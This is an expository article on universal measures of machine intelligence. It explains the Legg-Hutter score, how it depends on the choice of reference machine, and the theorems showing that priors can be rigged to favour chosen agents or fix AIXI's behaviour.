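# Can intelligence be measured without favouring some tasks? Reference machines and no-free-lunch theorems

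## How a universal score of intelligence is built

A universal measure of intelligence is a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, a single number for its general ability. Ordinary tests measure performance only on tasks that somebody has picked. An IQ test samples the skills that psychologists think important in humans, and a chess rating covers only chess. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have tried to avoid this human choice by averaging an agent's performance over every task that a computer could pose. If this worked, the measure would be task-neutral, meaning that it would rank agents without favouring tasks that humans chose. Critics reply that people still have to choose how much weight each task gets in the average.

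The best-known measure of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts that sentence among the closest things researchers have to a consensus. The rest of the 2007 paper translates the sentence into mathematics, roughly noun by noun.

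### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is whatever chooses the actions. Formally, it is a rule (also called a policy, and written π) that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on what carries out the rule, which could be a computer program, an incomputable function or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard.

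An environment, written μ, is the other half of the loop. It takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent learns the goal from it. Legg and Hutter use reward to teach a machine its goal, much as a person trains a dog by giving it treats for the right behaviour. The agent always pursues reward, but what earns reward differs between environments, so each environment includes a goal and serves as a task.

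Rewards arrive at different times, and something has to settle how they add up. Legg and Hutter compare a quick agent, which soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, with an explorer that averages only 0.2 for eighty cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much one cares about the distant future. The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay, but then somebody has to choose the factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without free parameters. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward, over the whole unending interaction, can never exceed 1. The value of an agent in an environment, written $V_\mu^\pi$, is then simply the total reward that one should expect the agent to collect.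 (The preference between early and late reward has not gone away. It now sits inside each environment, in the schedule on which that environment pays.)

One of the paper's own examples is small enough to work out by hand. There are two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle $k$ the environment pays $2^{-k}$ if the agent's last action differed from the one before it, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent must have acted twice before there is anything to compare, so the earliest payment comes in cycle 3 and is worth 1/8. An agent that always alternates collects

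$$\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{32}+\dots=\tfrac{1}{4},$$

and no agent can do better. An agent that always plays up has value 0. One that tosses a fair coin before every action earns each payment half of the time, so its value is 1/8. And an agent that plays up ten times in a row, then catches on and alternates for ever, gets 1/2048. Learning the trick late is worth almost nothing here, because of the payment schedule.

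Some games don't qualify for the score as they stand, because the player's total winnings can grow without limit. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. A player who always guesses "one" wins about half of the rounds, so the total keeps growing. The payments would have to shrink before this game could be included.

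### Which environments count, and for how much

The "wide range of environments" becomes every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Legg and Hutter considered including every environment that probability theory allows, but decided against it because that set is uncountably infinite and some of its members have no finite description. Computable environments can still be random, because the program only has to calculate probabilities, not predict outcomes. A very short program can specify that each coin toss has a one-half chance of heads, even though no short program can reproduce a typical record of a million tosses.

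This still leaves infinitely many environments, and the score has to combine an agent's values in all of them. Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight based on the length of a computer program. To interpret that length, we need to know which computer runs the program.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Many Turing machines do a single job, such as adding two numbers. A universal Turing machine, like a general-purpose computer, can do the job of any other Turing machine if it receives a description of that machine along with the input. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025), much as there can be any number of programming languages. Measuring program lengths requires choosing one of them, which is called the reference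 machine.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long irregular string almost always has high complexity. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so most strings have no short program. To extend this measure from strings to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define the complexity of an environment as the complexity of its number.

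The weight of an environment is then $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Every additional bit of program halves it. An environment of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits gets slightly less than a millionth. No computable environment gets zero. A weighting with this property is a universal prior; the word "prior" comes from reading each weight as the probability, before the agent has seen anything, that this is the environment it faces. Putting the parts together gives the Legg-Hutter score, which the two authors call universal intelligence:

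$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. The score is the sum of the agent's values in these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight. Suppose the shortest program for the alternating game had 30 bits (the true figure depends on the reference machine). Perfect play would then add $\tfrac14\times2^{-30}$, or about one four-billionth, to an agent's score, and coin-tossing would add half as much.

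The sum is perhaps easier to understand as an expected reward. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter version of the same work, point out that the score equals the agent's value in a mixture of all the environments. Suppose we draw an environment at random, each with probability $2^{-K}$, and place the agent in it without revealing which one it is. The score is the agent's expected reward. A technical condition on the reference machine ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. If they add up to less, the remaining probability counts as a reward of 0. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that no agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, because the computable environments include one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does and one that never gives any.

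Because the total weight is finite, a finite list of environments must carry nearly all of it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this, noting that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 is best taken as an illustration, since the cutoff depends on the reference machine.

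### Why simpler environments count for more

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite if that weight were positive and zero if it were zero. The weights must therefore differ, and for the total to be finite they must approach zero far down any list of environments, so extremely complex environments must get very little weight. This is at most a slight preference for simple environments, because the weights of the first trillion on the list could still be in any order.

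For the direction of the weighting Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that among hypotheses which fit the data one should prefer the simplest. An agent in an unknown environment is like a scientist with too little data. Many different environments fit everything it has seen so far, and they disagree about what comes next. IQ tests put people in this position all the time. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, on the theory that the $k$-th number is $2k$. But the polynomial

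$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth value is 58. Nothing in the four numbers rules it out. The people who set such tests mark 10 as correct all the same, and Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of what we mean by intelligent behaviour.

Legg and Hutter hold that using Occam's razor properly can matter more than succeeding. Suppose a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If you say "Yes" you get the note, and if you say "No" he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. The weights are meant to stop this player from being rated the more intelligent one. The game without the shooting normally has a shorter description,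 so it counts for more, and saying "Yes" earns more on average.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment may give full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject this whole line of justification, although as economists who favour judging decisions across a wide range of environments they have some sympathy with the project. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. The charge of vagueness does not seem to apply to Legg and Hutter, who replace the word with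 K, which is well defined once the reference machine is fixed. The second objection is harder to answer. The number series shows that people who write IQ tests reward the simple answer, but not that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. An example from human testing is also slightly awkward support for a measure that is not supposed to depend on humans in particular.

### Deep Blue, a basic learner and AIXI

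Legg and Hutter apply the score to several agents, arguing informally because nobody can compute the actual numbers. One is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue has a very high value in the chess environment, but it can do nothing except play chess, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner picks the action that looks best in the table, and otherwise it acts at random.

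The crude learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up some regularity in a great many simple environments where Deep Blue picks up none, and those environments have the large weights. Suppose chess took 1,000 bits. Deep Blue's mastery of it could then add at most $2^{-1000}$ to its score. The learner would make up that deficit many times over by scoring a hundredth of a point more than Deep Blue in a single 20-bit environment. So the learner ranks higher, and Legg and Hutter think a measure of general intelligence should rank it higher. Most people would probably agree that a chess machine is narrow. But the ranking depends on the weights. If chess carried nine tenths of the total, Deep Blue would easily rank higher.

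The crude learner beats an agent that acts at random. It cannot master the alternating game, because its table has no entry for its own previous action, but a learner with a memory of two cycles can. An agent that also plans two steps ahead does better still in environments where it must give up a small reward now for a larger one in the next cycle. Each agent keeps the abilities of the one before and adds more, so it should score higher under almost any sensible weighting. Legg and Hutter admit that with more sophisticated agents, it is usually difficult to establish which of two has the higher score.

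AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight $2^{-K}$, the same weight it has in the score. It then adjusts these weights according to how well each environment has predicted the observations and rewards so far. Before every action, it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all the environments at their current weights.

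Hutter had already defined an ordering of agents that mirrors AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived the score from that ordering, so it is no surprise that AIXI ranks first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound. It states that AIXI need not do best in each individual environment, but that no agent has a higher weighted average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that AIXI and the score should use the same reference machine.

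No program can work out K for every object, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact Legg-Hutter score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter defended the definition by comparing it to that of a random sequence, which mathematicians keep even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has no hidden pattern. They hoped that a practical test could approximate the score, for instance by generating environments at random and running the agent in each.

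### The claim to neutrality

The designer of an ordinary intelligence test has to decide how much weight to give logic puzzles, vocabulary and pictures, and Legg and Hutter observe that culture and theoretical outlook shape such decisions. Even the Stanford-Binet, a standard IQ test that covers both verbal and non-verbal reasoning, tests only the abilities that people consider important in humans. Legg and Hutter's own measure includes every computable task and bases the weights on program lengths. All the models of computation proposed so far are equally powerful, so computation looks like a fundamental notion that isn't specific to any culture or species. On this basis they write that "Universal intelligence does not depend on any subjective criteria" and that "Universal intelligence is in no way anthropocentric."

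Just before those two sentences, Legg and Hutter make a concession that is hard to reconcile with them. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and although switching machines changes every weight by at most a fixed factor, "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine." They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, and they suggest limiting how complex a reference machine may be. They warned in their 2006 paper that the change could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine, but by 2007 they held that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They support neither statement with a calculation, and the second depends heavily on what "natural" means.

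The argument from computation supports the neutrality of $E$, but not the neutrality of the weights. If all universal machines have the same power, the set of computable environments is the same whichever machine one picks. But two machines that can run all the same programs may still need programs of very different lengths for the same environment. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions that one can tilt the weights on purpose by measuring complexity relative to a body of knowledge about the world. Environments that fit this knowledge then become simpler and count for more.

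Leike accordingly writes the score with the weights left open:

$$\Upsilon_w(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}w(\mu)\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

Setting $w(\mu)=2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives the Legg-Hutter score for one particular reference machine. An IQ score is also a weighted sum of performances, with positive weights on a few dozen tasks and zero on all others, and so is any benchmark average. The dispute over task-neutral measures is about whether any choice of $w$ is neutral and how much the ranking changes under a different choice.

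## What changes when the reference machine changes

Legg and Hutter write that the fixed limit on how far a change of machine can alter the weights "affords us some protection". This limit comes from the invariance theorem, a basic result about Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem makes compression and prediction almost independent of the machine, but it does very little to stop a ranking of agents from depending on the machine.

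### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and U′. Since U is universal, some program makes it imitate U′, so that U treats whatever comes next on its tape as a program for U′. Call this program a translator and let its length be $c$ bits. Now let $p$ be the shortest program that produces an object $x$ on U′. The translator followed by $p$ produces $x$ on U. The shortest program on U may be shorter still, but it cannot be longer, so

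$$K_U(x)\le K_{U'}(x)+c .$$

Programs for a reference machine mark their own end, so U can detect where the translator stops and $p$ begins. A second translator, of $c'$ bits, lets U′ run the programs of U, and the same argument gives $K_{U'}(x)\le K_U(x)+c'$. The two translators can have very different lengths, but neither length depends on $x$.

The choice of reference machine makes little difference when compressing large files. If a file's shortest program on U is a million bits long, and the programs that translate between U and U′ are 1,000 bits long in each direction, then the file's shortest program on U′ is between 999,000 and 1,001,000 bits long, a difference of at most 0.1%.

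The weights behave differently, because K sits in the exponent. If we keep the numbering of the environments fixed and change only the machine, the theorem gives

$$2^{-c'}\,2^{-K_U(\mu)}\;\le\;2^{-K_{U'}(\mu)}\;\le\;2^{c}\,2^{-K_U(\mu)} .$$

With the same 1,000-bit translators, an environment's weight could rise or fall by a factor of $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines. But even a ten-bit translator, little longer than one typed character, could change the weight by a factor of 1,024.

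### Why prediction survives the change

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which dates from the early 1960s, weights and updates computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits in the same way that AIXI weights and updates environments. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard bound on its errors. If a program of $k$ bits generates the true sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to the wrong bit at each step add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence.

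The proof takes only a few lines. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the method gave to the $n$-th bit that actually came. The product $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$ is the probability that it gave at the outset to the first $n$ bits together. Up to a constant factor this can never fall below $2^{-k}$, because one hypothesis with roughly that weight predicted all of them correctly. Taking logarithms and leaving out the constant, we get

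$$\sum_n \ln\frac{1}{p_n}\le k\ln 2 ,$$

and since $1-p$ is never more than $\ln(1/p)$, the error probabilities $1-p_n$ have the same limit. If the method has to name a bit each time, it names the likelier one. Every wrong guess then means that $p_n$ was at most one half, which at least halves the product, so there is room for only about $k$ wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes this limit as tight, in a certain sense. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, extends the result to sequences that involve chance: the method makes finitely many errors whenever a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would.

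When the reference machine changes, a sequence with a 1,000-bit program on the old machine has a program of at most 1,200 bits on the new one, if the translator takes 200 bits. The limit on the total error rises by 139, from about 693 to about 832. Because the sequence is endless, the average error per bit still goes to zero, whichever machine is used.

This reassurance depends on the whole sequence being predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which the second bit of each pair copies the first but nothing determines the first. On the bits that a computable pattern fixes, the error probability still goes to zero. For some patterns, though, the sum of the errors grows without bound, although very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove for it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.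 A longer translator therefore multiplies the bound instead of adding to it. They don't know whether a better bound exists for patterns in general. For yes-or-no classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound that grows only polynomially. An agent often faces a problem similar to predicting selected bits, because much of what it observes has no bearing on its reward.

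### Two agents that change places

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 has a value of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and agent 2 has 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. On the first machine A has a complexity of 2 bits and B of 5 bits, so A has a weight of 1/4 and B of 1/32. Agent 1 scores

$$\tfrac14\times0.9+\tfrac1{32}\times0.2\approx0.231,$$

and agent 2 scores 0.100. A second machine could exchange the programs for A and B and otherwise work exactly like the first.

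| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score of agent 1 | Score of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.209 |

Agent 1 scores more than twice as high as agent 2 on the first machine, but well under half as high on the second. Neither agent's behaviour changes, and no complexity changes by more than three bits, which is trivial by the standards of the invariance theorem.

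How large must a lead be to survive any change of machine that the theorem allows? Every term in the score changes by a factor between $2^{-c'}$ and $2^{c}$, so the whole score does too. At worst, agent 1's score shrinks by the first factor while agent 2's grows by the second. Agent 1 is therefore certain to stay ahead if

$$\Upsilon(\pi_1)>2^{\,c+c'}\,\Upsilon(\pi_2),$$

and the theorem guarantees nothing about a smaller lead if the scores are all we know. With ten-bit translators each way, agent 1 would need more than a million times the score of agent 2.

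Leads of that size are hard to achieve because scores have an upper limit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the weights can be chosen symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. For instance, every environment could have an equally weighted twin that gives a reward of $1-r$ wherever the original gives $r$. A random agent ignores its rewards, so whatever it loses in one twin it gains in the other. Every agent scores below 1, so not even AIXI can score twice as much as the random agent. From the scores alone, the theorem can therefore guarantee AIXI's lead only if $2^{c+c'}$ is less than 2, which means that $c+c'$ must be less than one bit. Translator lengths are whole numbers of bits, so both must be zero, in which case K is the same on both machines and no weight has changed.

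The test fails to guarantee the lead, but that doesn't show that the random agent would ever catch up. The test is also stricter than necessary, because it counts reward that both agents collect, which cannot affect their order. A better test uses only the differences between the agents. Let $G$ be the weighted total of agent 1's advantages, over the environments where it does better, and let $L$ be the same total for agent 2. Agent 1 leads if $G$ is greater than $L$, and its lead is guaranteed to survive a change of reference machine if $G$ is more than $2^{c+c'}$ times $L$. In the example, the agents differ by 0.6 in each environment, so the environment with the shorter program decides the order. $G$ is eight times $L$, so the lead is guaranteed as long as $c+c'$ is under three bits. The scores alone guarantee it only up to about 1.2 bits.

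This finer test can show that a lopsided comparison survives a change of reference machine. When we compared Deep Blue with the crude learner, chess had a complexity of 1,000 bits, and the learner did a hundredth of a point better in one 20-bit environment. If Deep Blue did better only at chess, $G$ would be at least $2^{973}$ times $L$, and the learner's lead would survive any two translators with a combined length of up to 973 bits. But chess is not the only environment where Deep Blue can do better. An environment that rewards repeating one particular action is about as simple as an environment can be, and a machine that happens to be stuck on that action beats a learner that acts randomly one time in ten. $L$ also can't be zero for two agents that behave differently, because some computable environment rewards a choice that the worse agent makes and the better one doesn't. The order of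 two agents therefore usually depends on which of the simple environments are the simplest, and the invariance theorem doesn't determine that.

### How much of the weight is in simple environments

The total weight is at most 1, so at most four environments can have a weight of 1/4 or more, and at most 32 can have a weight of 1/32 or more. The reference machine determines which environments these are. With a 100-bit translator, the theorem allows an environment's complexity to rise from 2 bits to 102, which would cut its weight from a quarter of the largest possible total to less than one part in $10^{30}$. The same translator would change the complexity of a million-bit environment by at most 0.01%, but that environment's weight was negligible to begin with. In relative terms, then, the theorem constrains complexity least for the environments that count most.

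Legg and Hutter, discussing how to approximate the score, say that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* sets the cutoff at 100 bits. Individually, environments more complex than that are negligible. One of 101 bits has a weight of about $4\times10^{-31}$.

Long programs may together carry significant weight, even though each one carries very little. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but it can also nearly double the number of programs. For example, a weighting can give all strings of $n$ bits a combined share of $1/(n(n+1))$, divided equally among them. The shares for all lengths from 1 upwards add up to 1. Each string of 101 bits gets less than $2^{-101}$, yet the strings longer than 100 bits together hold 1/101 of the total, or about one percent. A universal prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction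 of its weight under this computable weighting. The share that a universal prior leaves for strings of more than $n$ bits therefore cannot shrink faster than a constant times $1/n$, which is much slower than halving with every bit.

No theorem puts the cutoff at 100 bits, but Alexander's criticism that the score favours agents who do well in simple environments does not depend on that figure. The weights are enough to support it, because any one simple environment can count for more than an enormous number of complex ones.

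### Whether data can wash the choice out

A common defence of universal priors is that the initial weights stop mattering once enough data have come in. Suppose one machine gives hypothesis H a million times the weight of hypothesis J, and J is true. Each bit that J predicts with certainty and H predicts with probability one half doubles J's weight relative to H's, so twenty such bits make up the deficit. More generally, the predictions of any two of Solomonoff's priors, suitably normalised, converge with probability 1, because anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other.

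The defence doesn't establish what to believe in the meantime. After ten zeros, the hypotheses "endless zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones" have both predicted perfectly, so the ratio of their probabilities is still the one the reference machine gave them at the start. Endless zeros has the shorter program on most familiar machines, but on some universal machines it doesn't.

The Legg-Hutter score has a more basic difficulty. The examiner sets its weights and never updates them, so data that correct an agent's beliefs about which environment it is in do not correct the weights. Even after an agent has played for ten thousand cycles and knows that it is in environment B, A still counts for 1/4 of a point and B for 1/32.

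The defence might still help with agents, if versions of AIXI built on different machines soon came to behave alike. But early differences matter more in a score that discounts later rewards than in a theorem about prediction over an infinite sequence. Leike and Hutter work with such a score, and they use the fact that two agents which act alike for the first $k$ cycles can differ in value by at most the share of the discount that remains. If each cycle counts for 95 percent of the one before, about 0.6 percent remains after 100 cycles. The 200-bit translator described earlier allowed up to 139 additional errors, which vanish in the average over an infinite sequence. But if an agent earns a reward for each correct prediction under this discount, and all 139 errors come at the beginning, it loses 99.9 percent of the reward it could have had.

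Legg and Hutter's original score has no discount, and each environment sets its own reward schedule. Some environments give the full reward whenever the agent first succeeds, however late. Others, like the alternating game, give most of their reward in the first few cycles. How much each kind counts again depends on the weights. Adding an explicit discount would not make the measure more neutral, since Alexander regards discounting as a set of arbitrary decisions with no known connection to intelligence.

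A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns the value of those actions but does not, in general, learn the value of the ones it doesn't take. If its prior makes it sure enough that a certain door leads to disaster, it never opens the door and never finds out whether it was right. They conclude that AIXI can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely, and that no counterpart of the invariance theorem holds for it. Their proof uses reference machines designed to mislead the agent. Adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the problem, but the agent then takes actions that it expects to turn out very badly.

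Even in pure prediction, the defence conflicts with another that supporters of Solomonoff's method need. No program can compute his priors. The usual reply is that people can use computable approximations, but the guarantee of convergence does not carry over to them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a construction in 1963 that shows why. For any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit, one can build a sequence by always choosing the bit that the method considers less likely, or 0 in a tie. Since the method is computable, so is the sequence. The method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable method therefore has a computable sequence that it can never learn, and this sequence can differ from one method to another.

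For example, one forecaster might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another splits its confidence equally between the fair coin and an endless run of zeros. If both see only zeros, the second becomes practically certain that only zeros will follow. The first still gives each new zero a probability of one half, and gives zero probability to the zeros going on for ever. After seeing the same evidence, they disagree about the whole future almost as much as two forecasters can. Nobody would offer the first as a serious approximation of Solomonoff's method, but serious approximations have blind spots too, and if those differ, nothing guarantees that the approximations will eventually agree.

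One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But they would then share an assumption about which computable patterns the world contains, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to need no such assumption. A defender might reply that the real prior is the incomputable one and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it. That would restore convergence if a brain or a computer could have an incomputable prior, but it seems more likely that a finite machine has whatever computable prior its behaviour expresses. In that case, data may never remove the reference machine's influence on any forecaster that people could build.

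## How a reference machine can be built to favour a chosen agent

Exchanging two short programs in the reference machine was enough to reverse the order of two agents. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any computable environment, a similar change can produce a universal machine on which that environment alone determines almost the whole Legg-Hutter score. An examiner who wants a particular agent to win therefore only has to find an environment that suits it and use the corresponding machine.

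### A machine with chess built in

Hibbard makes the new machine, U′, out of any universal machine U. He picks the environment μ that he wants to favour and a whole number $n$. U′ reads its program from the left, and there are three cases:

- If the program is the single bit 1, U′ runs μ.
- If it starts with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1, U′ runs for ever and produces nothing.
- If it starts with $n+1$ zeros, U′ treats the rest as a program for U and runs that.

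U′ is still universal, because it can run everything that U can run, at a cost of $n+1$ extra bits. But the shortest program for μ now has one bit, so μ has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs $n+1$ zeros in front of its old program. The weights on U added up to at most 1, so on U′ the weights of all the other environments together come to at most $2^{-(n+1)}$. Hibbard uses the slightly looser limit $2^{-n}$, which gives for every agent π

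$$\tfrac12V_\mu^\pi\;\le\;\Upsilon(\pi)\;<\;\tfrac12V_\mu^\pi+2^{-n}.$$

Let $\mu$ be a chess environment in which an agent that always wins has a value of 1, and let $n$ be 10, so that $2^{-n}$ is just under 0.001. Chess then has a weight of 0.5, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. A chess specialist with a value of 1 scores at least 0.5, even if it earns nothing anywhere else. A generalist with a value of 0.6 at chess scores between 0.3 and 0.301, even if it is perfect at everything else. Legg and Hutter's crude learner outranked Deep Blue because chess had a tiny weight. On this machine chess has nearly all the weight, so Deep Blue easily outranks the learner.

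The trick also works with a number smaller than ten. Suppose that on the old machine the specialist scored 0.1 and the generalist 0.6, and that U′ puts only two zeros in front of the old programs ($n=1$). The specialist now scores about $0.5+\tfrac14\times0.1=0.525$, and the generalist about $0.3+\tfrac14\times0.6=0.45$. Adding two bits to every old program is therefore enough to put the specialist ahead, even though the generalist scored six times as high on the old machine. A programming language with chess in its standard library would have a milder form of the same bias.

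To favour an agent that follows a fixed program, the examiner can choose an environment that rewards the agent as long as its actions match the program's and gives no reward after the first mismatch. The examiner can also use this method against AIXI. Hibbard describes an environment that gives AIXI no reward during the first $n$ cycles and gives some other agent the full reward in each of them. A program can implement this environment even though AIXI is incomputable, because everything AIXI could do in $n$ cycles fits into a finite table that the program can contain. If the early cycles carry most of the reward and the reference machine gives this environment a one-bit program, the other agent can outscore AIXI. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the score uses AIXI's own reference machine.

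Legg and Hutter had only suggested a limit on the machine. Hibbard went further, concluding that the measure is biased without some constraint. He repeated this conclusion in a journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

### Mixing one environment into a universal prior

Leike and Hutter obtained more general results by working with the weights directly. A universal prior gives every environment a positive weight, with a total of at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate the weights from below. We can multiply all the weights of any universal prior $w$ by a positive fraction $q$, however small, and then give an extra weight $q'$ to any one environment ρ, however strange, where $q+q'$ is at most 1. Every weight is still positive and the total is still at most 1, so the result is another universal prior.

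One of Leike and Hutter's examples uses an environment in which the first action determines every reward. An agent that starts with action α gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, and one that starts with β always gets 0. They call these outcomes heaven and hell. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the old prior is multiplied by 0.001, an agent that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001. No deterministic agent scores in between, although an agent that tosses a coin for its first action scores about 0.5. An agent's performance in all other environments can change its score by no more than 0.001.

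The lemma is about weights, but for sequence prediction, at least, each of these weightings comes from some reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) relies on an earlier theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which establishes that the priors of universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures, meaning the weighted averages that give every hypothesis in the class some weight.

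Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the bias that comes from choosing one. Young proves that every such average is itself the prior of a single universal machine. Conversely, the prior of any universal machine, including a rigged one, can be written as an average over all of them with suitable weights. Averaging therefore yields exactly the same set of priors, and one has to choose the weights instead of the machine.

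### A prior under which every agent ties

Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" can also remove all differences between agents, provided that the agents have a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some cycle $m$ don't count.

Suppose every action is either 0 or 1. Each program on the new machine starts with a key of $m$ bits, followed by a program for the old machine. In cycle $k$ the new machine reads the $k$-th bit of the key. If this bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the old program unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine flips the action first. Every old program therefore has $2^m$ versions, one for each key, all with the same weight.

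With a lifetime of one cycle, this is easy to check. Take a game that pays 1 for the action 0 and nothing for the action 1. Under the key 0 the game stays as it is, and under the key 1 it pays for the opposite action. The two versions have equal weight, so every agent can expect 1/2. In a longer life, each bit of the key works like a separate coin toss. Whatever the agent does in a cycle, and however cleverly it has reacted to earlier observations, the old program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. The agent's behaviour thus has no effect on its expected reward, and all agents have the same score. (With more than two actions, the machine arranges them in a circle and shifts the agent's choice along by a random number of places.)

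An AIXI that uses this prior assigns every action the same value, so its behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule its designer chose.

This machine works only for agents that live at most $m$ cycles. Any later actions reach the old programs unflipped, and the theorem no longer applies. The machine also has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, which weakens the guarantee for prediction as well. The true sequence's shortest program on this machine is therefore longer than $m$ bits, so the bound on a predictor's errors allows a mistake at each of the first $m$ steps.

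### A prior that keeps AIXI on a chosen policy

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior, called the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. The construction does not require a finite lifetime, but later rewards must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. They define value as a share of that total, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Let π be the chosen policy, which must be computable, and let ξ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter allow any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This class is slightly larger than Legg and Hutter's and includes ξ. Leike and Hutter use ξ to define a new environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities. Once the agent takes an action that π would not have taken, ν gives a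 reward of 0 for ever.

The dogmatic prior is a mixture of the two,

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where ε is a small positive number. By the mixing lemma, this is a universal mixture. As shares of the total, ν has $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and ξ has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

For ε = 0.1, AIXI assigns probability 0.909 to ν being the true environment and 0.091 to ξ. Suppose that AIXI has followed π so far and considers leaving it. Leaving is worth nothing in ν and at most 1, the highest possible value, in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.091. Staying is worth the same in both environments, which is π's expected value under the ordinary prior. If this is more than 0.1, following π is the only best action.

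AIXI then takes that action and learns nothing about the disaster that the dogmatic prior makes it expect if it departs from π. The two environments make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows π, so no observation can change their shares of the probability, which remain 0.909 and 0.091.

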